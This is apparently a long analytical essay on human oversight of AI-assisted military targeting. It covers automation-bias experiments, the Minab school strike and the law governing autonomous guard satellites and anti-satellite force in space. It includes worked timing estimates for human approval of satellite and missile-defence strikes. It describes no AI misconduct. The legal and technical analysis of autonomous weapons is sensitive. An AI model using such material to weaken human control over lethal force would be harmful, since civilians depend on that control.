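How much AI contributed to the Minab school strike is in dispute. Former military officials blamed people for giving Maven stale data. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported on 23 October that David Petraeus, a retired general, also believed a person made the final decision.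 The inquiry had not been published by then.

If Cooper and Petraeus are right, a person made the final decision to strike. That approval did not help, because the person apparently relied on the same false record as the software. Whether that person or a superior committed a crime depends on what they knew.

Psychologists would call the staff's reported mistake an error of omission, meaning that they failed to act because the machine gave no warning. It differs from an error of commission, in which someone follows a machine's wrong advice. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that checks for reasons to disqualify a target, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies. The function may also strengthen staff's belief that Maven will warn them if something is wrong.

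### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, that the researchers said came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

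Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. People with more background in AI may also have differed in other ways.

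Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. In easier rounds where the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

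Both groups made the opposite error far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. An army that worried only about excessive trust would miss this problem. In air defence, an operator who rejects a correct identification of an airliner could shoot it down.

People deferred much more in an experiment reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

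When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 per cent in the second (423 people). In those cases, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random.

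One likely reason for the difference is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only an uncertain memory. The studies also used different participants and tasks, so comparing them does not prove this explanation. Holbrook and colleagues did not recruit soldiers or try to reproduce real targeting procedures.

People can also defer too readily to other people. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then answered a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49 per cent of those with a robot and 48 per cent of those with a human changed their answer. Of the cadets who had changed, 93 per cent changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite priority. The study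 had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. But the result suggests that a second human may not be an independent check.

Some of the newest experiments test doctors who use large language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025 with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. After statistical adjustment, these doctors' diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than those of the doctors given error-free advice.

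Experience gives some protection against accepting a machine's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
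|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These studies measure errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect errors of omission, the kind officials described at Minab.

### Conditions that help people check

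More time helps only if people can use it to learn something. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but the researchers varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over the final image and still usually gave in. The Pakistani doctors had more than 12 minutes per case. When people think may matter more than how long they have. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced their reliance on bad AI advice, and they suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation.

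The case for independent information is stronger. People defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. It adds that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation may come from the same faulty data as the recommendation. At Minab, the useful evidence was the analyst's note about the site, which never reached the people choosing targets.

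A second machine can provide some of this independence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the doctors saw both aids together, the trial cannot show which one helped. The approach would fail if all the models made the same mistake, for example because they all relied on one outdated database.

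Training can help or harm, depending on what it teaches. The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues did not show that training caused it. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, which suggests they considered evidence of reliability. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their system, and the doctors' 20 hours of instruction did not protect them. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a weapon's software could therefore make its supervisors worse at catching the remaining mistakes, unless they regularly practise with examples that the software gets wrong.

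Every participant in these experiments was free to reject the advice, and many still followed it when it was wrong, so permission to refuse is not enough. In a real command, refusing can also harm an officer's career. RFE/RL reports that Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him. He believed the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. An officer who expects such treatment has a reason to pass the next alarm to superiors without questioning it.

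## Which law governs a threat judgement made in orbit?

The governing law depends on whether the states involved are already in an armed conflict. In peacetime, a state whose satellite disables another state's satellite may be using force, which the UN Charter forbids except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law determines which satellites a state may attack, and the Charter's limits on self-defence still apply. The space treaties add rules on consultation, responsibility and compensation.

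The guard satellite's software estimates whether an approaching object is dangerous, which is not the legal test in either situation. The law of self-defence depends on whether somebody is carrying out an armed attack, and IHL on whether the object is a military objective. A dead rocket stage on a collision course is dangerous but is not an armed attack. An enemy's military communications satellite on the far side of the Earth may be a lawful target in wartime even though it poses no danger to the guard satellite.

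### Force in peacetime

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main agreement on what states may do in space. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but not conventional weapons, so a state may lawfully put an armed guard satellite there. Article III requires states to act in space in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

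In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, identified by their scale and effects. In *Self-defence in outer space*, O'Meara (2025) applies this test to satellites and concludes that a state facing anything less must respond without force. The United States rejects the distinction and claims a right to defend itself against any illegal use of force. One State Department legal adviser argued that a threshold would encourage aggressors to launch a series of small attacks just below it. An American guard satellite could therefore have a lower threshold for firing than O'Meara thinks the law allows and still comply with the law as its own government understands it.

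No international court has ruled on what counts as force in space. According to *Humanity on the final frontier* (Kuplic and Sawmiller, 2024), no state had publicly accused another of using it there. Kuplic and Sawmiller, lawyers at US Space Command writing in a personal capacity, think that destroying another state's military satellite would probably be an armed attack, just as a cruise missile strike on an unstaffed munitions depot would be. Some people have argued that a state has no right to defend a satellite by force if no human life is at risk, because "satellites don't have mothers", but Kuplic and Sawmiller reply that the same is true of storage bunkers.

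Interference that does not damage the satellite is harder to classify. Jamming drowns out a satellite's radio signals, and dazzling floods its camera with laser light. Both can stop as soon as the operator switches off the equipment. Pobjie writes in *Outer Space, Military Uses of* that it is legally uncertain whether such temporary effects amount to force. The answer may depend largely on the effects on the ground. Air traffic control relies on satellite navigation, so false signals could make airliners crash, while the same interference over an empty ocean might be a nuisance. The guard satellite's sensors can detect the interference but not its effects on the ground.

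### Approaches and imminent attacks

If the approaching object has not done anything yet, the guard satellite would be disabling it on the basis of a prediction, and O'Meara leaves open whether the law permits this. Some states and scholars accept a limited right to act against an imminent armed attack, while others allow a state only to halt or repel an attack that is already happening. Britain has long accepted the broader right, as its attorney general told Parliament in 2004. If the narrower view is correct, the guard satellite could not lawfully disable an object that is merely approaching, however accurate its software is.

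On the broader view, the attack must still be imminent, and a spacecraft's closeness to a satellite is weak evidence of that. In 2020 an American servicing craft, MEV-1, docked with a satellite at its owner's request. In 2022 China's Shijian-21 captured a dead navigation satellite and moved it out of the way. A craft that can do this could also seize a satellite without its owner's consent.

Governments disagree about what they have seen in orbit. When the Russian satellite Cosmos 2543 released an object in July 2020, the United States called it a weapons test and Russia called it a satellite inspection. The two governments had political reasons to disagree, but the object's movement alone did not show who was right. Software that classifies objects mainly by their movement would have the same difficulty telling a weapons test from an inspection.

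An act that leaves no lasting damage could be evidence of a much larger attack. American early-warning satellites detect the heat of missile launches and would give the first warning of a nuclear strike. Kuplic and Sawmiller argue that dazzling them could indicate that a country intends a surprise nuclear strike, and so might count as an imminent threat. That would depend on the wider situation, such as whether the two countries were already in a crisis. The sensors might also be faulty or be detecting something harmless, as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

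Simonen (2026), in *Use of Armed Force in Outer Space*, wants states to prioritise clarifying the limits of self-defence in space, because unclear rules encourage each government to act on its own interpretation. An operator who programs a guard satellite has to choose an interpretation in advance, including how close an object may come before the satellite treats an attack as imminent.

The law of self-defence does not specify who must make that choice. O'Meara writes about "decision makers" and military planners but does not discuss automated decisions. The American military manual says that resorting to force may raise questions of national policy for the president to decide. This is some evidence that governments expect a person, and a very senior one, to make the decision. But the manual describes how one government divides its work, and a president could give a satellite standing permission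 to fire.

### Necessity and proportionality

A state under attack may use only necessary and proportionate force. Force is necessary only if nothing else is likely to stop the attack. Alternatives include diplomacy and a cyber operation that briefly disables the other satellite without causing a collision. Moving the threatened satellite might also be enough. If the software can only fire or wait, a person has to consider these options.

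The state must also direct its response at the attacker. O'Meara thinks the state needs a reasonable and objective basis, assessed in good faith, for concluding who the attacker is. A missile launched from Earth is fairly easy to trace, but a laser, a jammer or a weapon already in orbit is much harder. The UN register of space objects does not show whether a satellite is military, and some satellites are not on it.

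A state that disables the wrong satellite has used force unlawfully, and if the harm is grave enough, it has committed an armed attack. The other state may then defend itself. If both states had armed guard satellites, one wrong classification could start an exchange of attacks in which each side believed it was acting in self-defence.

Article 51 requires states to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council. O'Meara argues that the report must contain enough information for others to judge whether the state identified its attacker correctly. A government that relied on a software classification would therefore have to explain it. This requires record-keeping, which a reference to traceability would have supported, but states dropped that reference from the 2026 elements.

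Proportionality has a different meaning here from the one it has in IHL. It concerns the state's whole response and requires a state to do no more than is needed to stop the attack, taking account of the harm to civilians and other countries. O'Meara draws three strong conclusions:

- Weapons that create debris are nearly always unlawful in self-defence, except perhaps when a state's survival is at stake.
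- A state should generally leave alone satellites that provide navigation and other essential services, even if it could disrupt them only briefly.
- If a state can defend itself by striking a military target on Earth, such as a remote control station, it should do that instead of attacking a satellite.

The first conclusion is the most persuasive, because debris endangers every country's satellites. The preference for targets on Earth is more doubtful, since a strike on another state's territory may kill people and could provoke a stronger response than disabling an uncrewed spacecraft would. O'Meara acknowledges that no state has yet used an anti-satellite weapon in self-defence, so these conclusions can't be tested against state practice.

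### How IHL reaches orbit

An international armed conflict begins when states resort to armed force against each other. The guard satellite's first shot could therefore start one, and IHL would arguably govern that shot as well as the fighting that followed. After that, each attack must comply with IHL and stay within the limits of lawful self-defence.

IHL applies in space for two reasons. Article III of the Outer Space Treaty makes international law in general applicable there, and the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that IHL applies to "all forms of warfare" and to weapons of the past, present and future. In *How would IHL apply to hostilities in outer space?*, Berrang (2023), a legal adviser at the German defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, relies on both. According to the ICRC's *Weaponization of space not inevitable*, several delegations to a UN working group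 have made the same point as the Court.

Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* reports that in early 2023 Russia and China both acknowledged that IHL applies in space as it does everywhere, but did not agree that the working group was the right place to discuss it. The ICRC's *Military operations in space* says that applying IHL does not encourage states to put weapons in space or make hostilities there legitimate. This addresses the possible worry that discussing the rules of war in space makes war there seem acceptable.

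The CCW is of little help, because Article 1 limits it to armed conflicts. Even if its preamble had contained the principle of human responsibility, it would not have covered a satellite that fires in peacetime. The convention's ban on blinding lasers does not cover lasers aimed at satellites' cameras, because it protects only people's eyes.

Additional Protocol I is an awkward fit for a different reason. Article 49(3) applies the Protocol's rules on protecting civilians from attack to "land, air or sea warfare" that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. It does not list warfare in space, although an attack on a navigation satellite could endanger people on the ground. If debris destroyed only a civilian weather satellite, there might be no direct damage on land.

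Customary law does not have this limitation, so lawyers can rely on its rules of distinction and proportionality. But those rules address the parties to a conflict, not the people who plan attacks, which weakens the claim that a person must make the judgement. A government that denied the Protocol covers satellites would still have to assess its attacks, but it could more easily argue that software may do some of the assessing.

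Two groups of experts have tried to set out how existing law applies to military activities in space, in the McGill Manual of 2022 and the Woomera Manual of 2024. Neither manual binds states, but both recognise the right of self-defence in space. Rule 38 of the Woomera Manual extends the ordinary proportionality rule to attacks "involving a military space operation", according to lecture slides published by ISMLLW (2024), a society for military law. The rule addresses "a Party to an armed conflict", so it does not settle whether a person or a program must weigh the expected harm. The lecturer also warned that many gaps remain because states have done little in space that could count as state practice.

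### What counts as an attack on a satellite

IHL's rules on attacks apply only to acts of violence against the adversary. An attack in this sense is different from an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter. In wartime, a single shot at a military satellite is an attack under IHL even if it would have been too minor to trigger the right of self-defence in peacetime.

Lawyers disagree about operations that disable a satellite without damaging it. Kuplic and Sawmiller imagine someone sending a communications satellite a false command that turns its antennas towards the sun, then overwriting its software so that nobody can turn them back, which leaves the satellite intact but permanently useless.

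The ICRC would call disabling a satellite an attack, even without physical damage. It argues that the rules would otherwise fail to protect civilians who depend on the satellite for power or water. Five American military-law specialists disagreed in a 2020 submission to the International Criminal Court, arguing that an attack must cause death, injury or physical damage, so electronic jamming is not enough. Their position is closer to the word "violence", but it would oddly count a small dent in a satellite as an attack while excluding a permanent loss of function without physical damage.

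The disagreement affects how much of the principle of human responsibility applies to a satellite's threat judgement. If jamming is not an attack, neither the duty to verify a target before attacking it nor the proportionality rule applies. The state must still take constant care to spare civilians, because that duty covers all military operations. But that duty is much less specific, so a requirement that a person assess each case would be harder to derive from it.

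| What the guard satellite does | In peacetime | In an armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the protected satellite away | Not force, but it must show regard for other users of space | Not an attack |
| Briefly jams the approaching object | Unclear whether this is force | Not an attack if the definition requires damage; the ICRC's view depends on whether the object is disabled |
| Disables it permanently without damage | Unclear, though the effects may be grave enough | An attack according to the ICRC; others disagree |
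| Rams or shoots it | Force, and lawful only in self-defence | An attack |

Jamming is therefore the response with the fewest clear legal limits. A government might see it as the safest action to leave to software, since a mistake is usually reversible. That makes sense for a ten-second interruption to a television channel, but less so for navigation signals, which other satellites use to find their positions and avoid collisions.

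### Satellites with several users

In wartime, software could not establish whether a satellite was a lawful target just by identifying it correctly. Most satellites serve both civilians and armed forces, but IHL classes each one as either a military objective or a civilian object, depending largely on what people use it for.

A satellite's ownership is a poor guide to who uses it. The European company Airbus built the communications satellite Express AM7 for a Russian state company, which owns and operates it, but a German firm sells some of the satellite's capacity to governments and private customers in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. In 2022 Russia warned that commercial satellites with military uses could become legitimate targets, an apparent reference to services such as Starlink, which supplies internet connections to Ukraine's army and civilians. A satellite used in that way can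 be a military objective under IHL. O'Meara nevertheless advises a state acting in self-defence to avoid attacking such a satellite altogether, because the attack would also harm people who have nothing to do with the aggressor.

A civilian satellite can also become a military objective because of its intended future use. Kuplic and Sawmiller think most states would require specific intelligence of that intention. Their examples include military contracts, modifications to the satellite and changes in its orbital behaviour. A guard satellite may be able to detect a change of orbit, but it cannot detect a contract. A change of orbit can have many causes, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

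Whether a satellite is a lawful target can change while someone is assessing it. Military users sometimes switch rapidly between frequencies or satellites to avoid jamming, so a radio link that carries military orders may carry only civilian calls a moment later. If the users can switch almost without interruption, destroying the satellite may also bring no definite military advantage, and without that advantage it is not a lawful target.

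An attacker who decides that a shared satellite is a military objective still has to consider its civilian users. The ICRC counts the foreseeable harm from losing the civilian service. According to Kuplic and Sawmiller, the United States, Denmark and Israel see no legal duty to count damage to the shared object itself, and the American manual also leaves out "mere inconveniences or temporary disruptions". Two operators could therefore feed the same facts into their software and get different answers about whether an attack is proportionate.

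Berrang and the ICRC would require an attacker to disable only the military part of a satellite if feasible, perhaps by jamming a single transmitter. Disabling only that part is harder when an army has paid to put its own equipment on a commercial satellite, because the equipment shares the satellite's power and steering. Kuplic and Sawmiller think most lawyers would then treat the whole satellite as a military objective.

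### Debris that outlasts the conflict

Fragments of a bomb keep moving in orbit, whereas on Earth gravity limits how far they travel. A piece one centimetre across can damage most spacecraft. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at an altitude of 845 kilometres. Within three months the debris had spread to altitudes between 200 and more than 4,000 kilometres, and over 2,800 pieces large enough to track were still in orbit in 2024. O'Meara reports that fragments from the test struck a small Russian satellite in 2013.

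An attacker therefore has to predict harm to satellites that nobody has built yet. Collisions also create more debris that can cause further collisions. In the worst case, this chain reaction, known as the Kessler syndrome, would make some orbits unusable for decades. The ICRC seriously doubts that anyone who destroyed a satellite by collision or explosion could limit the effects as the law requires. Berrang suggests that an attacker may have to start with the methods that create the least debris, for example by trying a cyber operation before a missile.

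The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The American armed forces have software that estimates the damage a bomb will do to buildings and people nearby, but it does not cover satellites. The mass and structure of an enemy satellite are probably secret, so its fragments are hard to predict. NASA has a model that estimates the risk to astronauts after a satellite breaks up, which suggests that a similar model is possible for targeting.

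This uncertainty leads Kuplic and Sawmiller to their clearest statement about the human role: "Good human judgement is always required for targeting decisions". They add that it matters even more when nobody can quantify the risk in a familiar way. Their opinion deserves some weight because they advise on such operations, but it is weak evidence of law, since they are not speaking for the United States and do not identify a rule that requires a human. An officer also cannot judge a debris cloud by intuition, and needs a computer model to predict where the fragments will go before deciding how much danger to other people's satellites is acceptable.

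### The space treaties' own rules

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. That rule goes further than the general rules on when a state is responsible for a company's conduct.

Pobjie describes two ways to read the article. On the first reading, it makes the company's acts the state's own for all purposes. If a commercial guard satellite disabled a foreign spacecraft, the company's government would itself have used force, and perhaps committed an armed attack, even though no official had decided to. On the second, the article only establishes who is liable for the damage. This reading avoids treating a company's software error as an act of war by its government, and it fits the agreement on liability that states concluded five years later.

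Article VI also requires states to authorise and continually supervise what private companies do in space. This is the closest the treaty comes to a duty of oversight, but it does not require people to supervise machines. A regulator could comply by licensing the satellite, inspecting its software and requiring reports, without anyone having to approve each manoeuvre.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to have due regard for one another's interests. A state must consult the others first if it has reason to believe that an activity it plans would cause potentially harmful interference with their peaceful use of space. Programming an autonomous satellite to jam any object that comes too close is arguably such a plan. If so, the state would have to consult when it adopted the plan, long before it knew which satellite it might jam.

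Article IX has had little practical effect. No state held or demanded a consultation under it in the treaty's first 56 years. The international rules against harmful radio interference largely exempt military equipment. A state that is lawfully defending itself may suspend its duties under the space treaties as far as they are incompatible with its defence. A state whose software mistook a harmless visiting spacecraft for an attacker would not have that excuse, so it might have broken Article IX as well as the Charter.

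### Fault when software chose the manoeuvre

The 1972 Liability Convention sets two standards for damage caused by space objects. The launching state pays for damage on the ground, or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. It pays for damage in orbit only if the damage is due to "its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible". The Convention does not define fault. One reading is that a state is at fault when it breaches a legal duty, such as due regard. Another is that somebody must have failed to take reasonable care.

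Software is not a person for whom a state is responsible, so a claimant has to find fault in what people or the state did. Suppose the guard satellite dodges an approaching object and hits a third country's satellite. If the guard satellite's engineers never gave it data on other satellites' orbits, their carelessness is easy to identify. If it had good data but the other satellite had changed course a minute earlier without notice, perhaps nobody was at fault, and the third country would bear the loss.

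If the guard satellite disables a weather satellite that it has classified as a weapon, the software has done what people authorised it to do on finding a match, whereas the collision with the third country's satellite was an accident. The claimant can argue that those people were at fault for giving that permission when they knew, or should have known, how often the software was wrong. The owner might reply that the tests were good and the mistake was reasonable. It is not settled whether a reasonable mistake is an excuse, either here or when civilians are killed by accident in war.

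A tribunal would go too far if it avoided these inquiries by treating the decision to let software choose manoeuvres as a fault in itself. Automatic avoidance may prevent collisions that a slower human controller would cause, and the Convention reserves liability without fault for damage on the ground and to aircraft. It would be more reasonable to infer fault when an operator cannot explain why its satellite moved, because the operator has the software and the records, and the claimant usually has neither.

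No court has ruled on any of this. When a defunct Russian satellite and a working American commercial one collided in 2009, neither country brought a claim under the Liability Convention. If states cannot settle a claim by negotiation, either can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to that.

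## What would the principle require of a satellite that judges threats?

If a satellite only moves out of the way, the principle requires little more than that a state answer for the result. Jamming requires limits that a person sets in advance and can withdraw. Before a satellite destroys another satellite, a person would in practice have to examine that object, because nobody can know beforehand that everything that comes close will be hostile. Defence against missiles is different, since a missile is a weapon whoever owns it.

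### What satellites already do without people

Most parts of an armed guard satellite exist, but in separate machines. Early-warning satellites have detected the heat of missile launches since the 1970s. They carry no weapons, and officers on the ground assess their alarms, as they did during the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

Some newer satellites analyse their own data. In 2020 the European Space Agency launched PhiSat-1, a small satellite with a chip that recognised cloudy pictures and discarded them before transmission. *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (Ormsbee, 2025) cites an Omani satellite, launched in November 2024, that uses AI to process data in real time.

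SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites also move by themselves to avoid collisions, and did so tens of thousands of times in the first half of 2024. Their software has an easier task than a guard satellite's, because it only has to estimate whether two objects will collide and does not have to judge why the other object is approaching.

Ormsbee, who teaches law at the US Air Force Academy, writes that a Pentagon research programme called Blackjack showed that satellites could adjust their orbits, change their communications and respond to potential threats without human intervention. The US Space Development Agency also plans a constellation capable of "autonomous threat response". That phrase could refer to a satellite moving or changing its radio frequency rather than using force.

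The United States, Russia, China and India have all demonstrated anti-satellite weapons, according to *From the Legal Vacuum to Autonomous ASAT (Anti-Satellite Weapons)* (Ricci Bitti, 2025). Ricci Bitti describes autonomous versions as still experimental and says secrecy makes their capabilities hard to establish.

A "bodyguard" satellite would stay near a valuable satellite and watch, block or disable spacecraft that approach it. In 2019 France's defence minister announced plans for small patrol satellites and for lasers that could blind an adversary's spacecraft. India was reportedly planning bodyguard satellites by 2025. It is unclear whether they would count as weapons, because states have never agreed on what a space weapon is (Simonen, Ayala Arboleda and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Autonomy and Security Studies*).

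The most ambitious plan is Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. It includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while their engines are still burning. The US Space Force awarded contracts for prototypes in November 2025.

| Capability | Status |
|---|---|
| Detecting missile launches from orbit | Fielded |
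| Analysing data on board | Fielded on some satellites |
| Avoiding collisions without a controller | Fielded |
| Coordinating a group of satellites without a controller | Tested |
| Destroying a satellite with a missile | Tested by states on their own satellites |
| Attacking a satellite autonomously | Experimental |
| Guarding a satellite with an armed or blocking spacecraft | Planned |
| Intercepting missiles from orbit | Planned, with contracts for prototypes |

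The Congressional Research Service confirmed in March 2026 that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. It noted that such weapons could operate where communications are poor or an enemy has cut them. A satellite under attack could easily lose communications in this way.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, exempts some of them from review by senior officials, and two of the exemptions fit guard satellites fairly well. One covers supervised weapons that target equipment to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. The other covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include jamming. If "vehicles" includes spacecraft, an American guard satellite might not need the senior review, though its operators would still have to exercise appropriate judgement.

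### When classification becomes part of a weapon

A satellite's software goes beyond decision support once its classification triggers force without human intervention, even if a different satellite carries the weapon. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. If one satellite identifies a target and another automatically shoots it, the two together fit that description. A missile-warning network that could launch interceptors by itself would also fit. Under the capability test in the 2026 elements, the network would count as autonomous even if officers had so far approved every launch.

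The word "lethal" does not exclude weapons that only attack uncrewed satellites, because the December draft covered systems used to damage or destroy objects without killing anyone. It is less clear whether the draft covered jamming, which may do no damage.

Sometimes a person chooses the target but leaves the timing to software. A controller might select a suspicious spacecraft by its catalogue number and order the guard satellite to jam it if it comes within five kilometres. In the GGE's last week, one delegation objected to draft wording that would have exempted a system only if people also determined the moment of engagement. It argued that the essential question is who determines the target, according to a United Nations transcript.

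That seems right for a spacecraft that analysts have studied for weeks, as long as their information is still correct when the spacecraft crosses the line. But if the order is to jam *anything* that comes within five kilometres, the controller has drawn a boundary and left the software to find the targets. On the Chair's explanation of the text, such a system is autonomous.

Diplomats in Geneva seem to have given little thought to cases like these. UNODA's programme for the March 2026 session describes a field manual with realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, but does not mention space.

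### A weather satellite changes course

In the mistake that the International Institute of Space Law working group imagined, suppose the civilian craft is a weather satellite that fires its thrusters to avoid a piece of debris. Its new path takes it towards a military communications satellite with an armed guard nearby. The guard satellite's software then goes through five steps:

1. **Detection.** A camera picks up a moving point of light 50 kilometres away.
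2. **Tracking.** Repeated measurements show where the object is going. The software predicts that it will pass 300 metres from the communications satellite, give or take a kilometre.
3. **Classification.** The object's size and brightness match the profile of a spacecraft that can manoeuvre and perhaps grab another satellite.
4. **Inference of intent.** Because the object has just changed course towards the protected satellite, the software labels the approach hostile.
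5. **Response.** The guard satellite moves its companion away, jams the visitor or destroys it.

Better sensors would help with the first three steps. More measurements make the predicted path more accurate, and the software can compare the object with a catalogue of known satellites. But better sensors would not reveal intent, because debris avoidance, an inspection, a jammed thruster and an attack could all produce the same path.

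Most of the information that would settle the question is on the ground. The weather satellite's operator has the manoeuvre plan and the debris warning that prompted it, and a controller could telephone the operator to ask. Human approval is therefore useful if the controller has time to telephone.

People can also find an approach ambiguous. In 2021 China's Tiangong space station moved twice to avoid Starlink satellites. Ormsbee reports that a Chinese source questioned whether SpaceX was deliberately testing China's sensitivity to close approaches. In its complaint to the United Nations, China said one satellite had been manoeuvring continuously and that its strategy was unknown. An armed satellite assigned to protect the station might have judged that this behaviour closely matched an attack.

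That same year, a Starlink satellite came dangerously close to one belonging to the internet company OneWeb. Both companies' automated systems detected the risk, but the incident started an argument about how such systems should communicate. Ormsbee proposes that automated systems consult one another instantly, because the consultations between governments in the Outer Space Treaty are too slow. If the weather satellite had announced its manoeuvre, the guard satellite would have had an innocent explanation to consider. But an attacker could send a false announcement, so after receiving one the guard satellite should treat an attack as less likely but still possible.

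### How much time people have

An object 50 kilometres away that closes at 10 metres per second will arrive in 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. One that is 1,000 kilometres away and closes at 10 kilometres per second will arrive in 100 seconds. These figures assume a straight path at constant speed. Neighbouring satellites follow curved paths around one another, but the figures show roughly how much the arrival times differ.

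A spacecraft sent to inspect, dock with or seize another usually approaches slowly, because it must nearly match the other's speed. Fast approaches occur when two orbits cross or a missile arrives from the ground. The weather satellite is approaching slowly, so in principle there is plenty of time to find out what it is doing.

The working group mentions communication delays as an obstacle to human control. Those delays matter for a probe near Mars, but they are tiny in Earth orbit. A radio signal takes about an eighth of a second to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, and a few thousandths of a second to reach one in low orbit.

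The main difficulty is gaps in contact. A satellite at an altitude of 500 kilometres circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and is in view of any one ground station for roughly ten minutes at most. On many orbits it never comes into view of the station, because the Earth has turned underneath it. With only one station, the guard satellite could be out of contact for the whole 83-minute approach.

Governments can fill the gaps with more ground stations or relay satellites. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above the same place, so one station can remain in contact with it. Whether a person has time to decide therefore depends partly on what the government bought. A government that paid for only one ground station would have a weak excuse if it later said there was no time to ask anyone. UNODA's account of an event on military procurement similarly notes that armed forces specify the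 requirements for human-machine interaction when they buy a system.

The 100-second case is harder, but warning can come before the guard satellite's own camera detects the object. Radars and telescopes on the ground track larger objects and can often predict a close pass days ahead. A missile from the ground usually takes several minutes to reach a satellite, and an early-warning satellite should detect the launch. If nobody passes on this information, tracking, classification, communication, the controller's decision and the response must all fit into the 100 seconds. Suppose the first three take 40 seconds and the response must begin 30 seconds before impact. The controller then has 30 seconds, which is enough to press a key but hardly enough to find out who owns the object.

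Space-based missile defence leaves even less time for a person to decide. The engines of an intercontinental missile burn for roughly three to five minutes. If they burn for 180 seconds and sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track the missile, an interceptor averaging six kilometres per second could travel 810 kilometres before the engines stop. If a person took another 30 seconds to approve the interceptor's launch, it could travel only 630 kilometres.

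The area that an interceptor can defend grows with the square of that distance, so the 30-second delay reduces it by about 40 per cent, and the state would need about 65 per cent more interceptors to cover the same area. A ten-second delay would require about 17 per cent more. These rough figures ignore the time an interceptor takes to accelerate, but they show that human approval makes the system more expensive without necessarily making it impossible.

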